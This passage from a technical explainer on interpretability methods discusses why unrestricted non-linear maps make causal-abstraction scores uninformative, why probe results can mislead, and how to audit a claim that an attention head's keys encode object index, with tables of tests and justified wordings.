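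Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that almost any algorithm then fits any network that solves the task. The proof needs four more conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all texts can.
- Different inputs give different hidden states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
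- The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

If every prompt has its own hidden state, an unrestricted map can identify the prompt from its state and look up whatever the hypothesis requires, such as "second" or "Joe". After the swap, it can convert the result into a state that gives the predicted answer. Because the map can achieve a perfect score this way, the score is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

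Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Their hypothesis had one internal variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy in models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training.

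A perfect map may exist but be hard to find. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, the maps never got far above 50 percent for the hypothesis that the network copies its first input. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. In the experiment with names, the maps also failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training data.

Restricting the map to rotations makes it possible for a hypothesis to fail. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained Pythia model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. In the small network, two of the hypotheses fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier ones with linear maps, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps. However, a linear map can miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored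 higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues admit that they have no formal reason to prefer linear maps, and advise choosing the type of map case by case.

The restriction to linear maps has a better justification inside a single attention head. For a fixed query, the score before the softmax is a linear function of the key, so the head can use only information that lies along linear directions in its keys. A researcher who used a non-linear map would credit the head with abilities it lacks. This argument doesn't apply to the residual stream, because later layers process it non-linearly.

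An experimenter can check how much of any map's score comes from the map itself by training the same kind of map on a copy of the model with random weights. They can also fit a map of the same size to a rival hypothesis. If the maps for "index" and "name" fit equally well on prompts where the two hypotheses predict different answers, the scores aren't evidence for one over the other.

### What a failed probe can't rule out

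A token can play a part in retrieval even if a probe can't find the answer there, but researchers sometimes rule the token out on that evidence. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* shows why this is a mistake. Its prompts list entities, each followed by a one-token task, and then ask for one entity's task. In four models, a probe at the entity's token identified the entity every time but its task only 1.7 to 5.4 percent of the time, where chance was 4 percent.

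The causal mask guaranteed this result, because the task comes after the entity. The entity's token could still carry the address that the model uses to find the task, as with the names in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments.

To test a suspected address, the experimenter swaps it, predicts which answer should change, and checks that the answers about the other entities stay the same. Patching in a state from an unrelated prompt shows how much of the effect comes from general disruption. Decoding the answer itself requires probing a later token. Probes at the question identified the correct task in 51 to 86 percent of cases in five models.

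Wrong answers are similarly ambiguous. If chance is 4 percent, a model that answers 52 percent of questions correctly may have lost half of the pairs, or it may have kept them all but failed to retrieve half.

A successful probe can mislead too. In the same study, averages of the states at each slot in the list explained 98.1 to 99.9 percent of the variance in seven of eight models. A probe trained on a fixed template can therefore easily identify an item's place, even if the model has never counted the items.

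### An audit of "this head's keys encode object index"

Suppose researchers make this claim about a head in a RoPE model and offer two results, both from prompts in which every fact had four tokens. First, the head still attended to "jam" after they swapped the second and third facts of our prompt. Second, a linear probe on the head's keys identified the first, second and third foods with 98 percent accuracy.

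The swap rules out a head that always attends to the second food, to token 7 or to the token ten places back, since all three predict "pie". But because the model recomputed the query, the swap can't distinguish between matches on index, name, pointer or a newly computed position, which all predict "jam". The probe can't separate index from token position when the facts are equal in length. If the researchers took the keys after rotation, the probe may have detected the rotation itself.

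The list below gives the missing tests in order of increasing effort. The first applies the existing probe, with keys taken before rotation, to new prompts. The next three need only edited text and a saved query. The fifth needs directions for order, estimated from other prompts with varied names, foods and fact lengths.

| Test | Object index | Token position | Distance | Name in previous fact | Name "Joe" | Pointer to "jam" |
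|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Filler before the list: food the probe labels "second" | jam | ale | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |
| 2. Facts 2 and 3 swapped, query frozen | pie | pie | pie | pie | jam | jam |
| 3. Filler before the list and before the question, query frozen | jam | ale | pie | jam | jam | jam |
| 4. "Tim loves tea." replaces the first fact, query frozen | jam | jam | jam | no match | jam | jam |
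| 5. Order directions exchanged between the keys at "jam" and "pie" | pie | jam | jam | jam | jam | jam |

A binding ID that the model assigns in order predicts the same results as an object index in every row. The fifth test needs a control with random directions of the same rank, and a check that the new keys stay within the range of natural keys. Its result is hard to interpret if superposition makes the directions for order and name overlap.

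The researchers need a sixth test only if they also want to make a claim about the model's answers. They would repeat the fifth edit and measure the lead of "pie" over "jam", once as usual and once with later heads frozen, to detect backup heads. If the head's match on order contributes to the answer, the edit should increase this lead.

The table gives the strongest wording that each stage permits if the results favor the index.

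| Evidence so far | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| Original swap and probe | In lists of equal-length facts, the head follows the fact in question, and its keys distinguish the foods by order or token position. |
| Test 1 | A probe can decode the order of the foods from the head's keys, even when their token positions change. |
| Test 2 | With its query fixed, the head does not choose a food by the person's name or by a pointer to the food. |
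| Tests 3 and 4 | The head's choice fits an object index or an ordered binding ID, and doesn't fit token position, distance or the previous name. |
| Test 5 | The head's keys encode the order of the items, and the head uses this order to direct its attention. |
| Test 6 | The head's use of order affects the model's answer. |

Even the last wording uses the phrase "order of the items" because none of these tests shows whether the index counts facts, names or foods. To find out, the researchers would need lists such as "Ann and Max love ale. Joe loves jam."

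If "pie" and "jam" both score well above "ale" in the second test, on individual prompts as well as on average, the head probably uses both order and the name, and the claim should mention both. If only "jam" scores well above "ale", the researchers can stop testing. The head's keys may still contain an object index, as the probe suggested, but the head isn't using it to choose between the foods.
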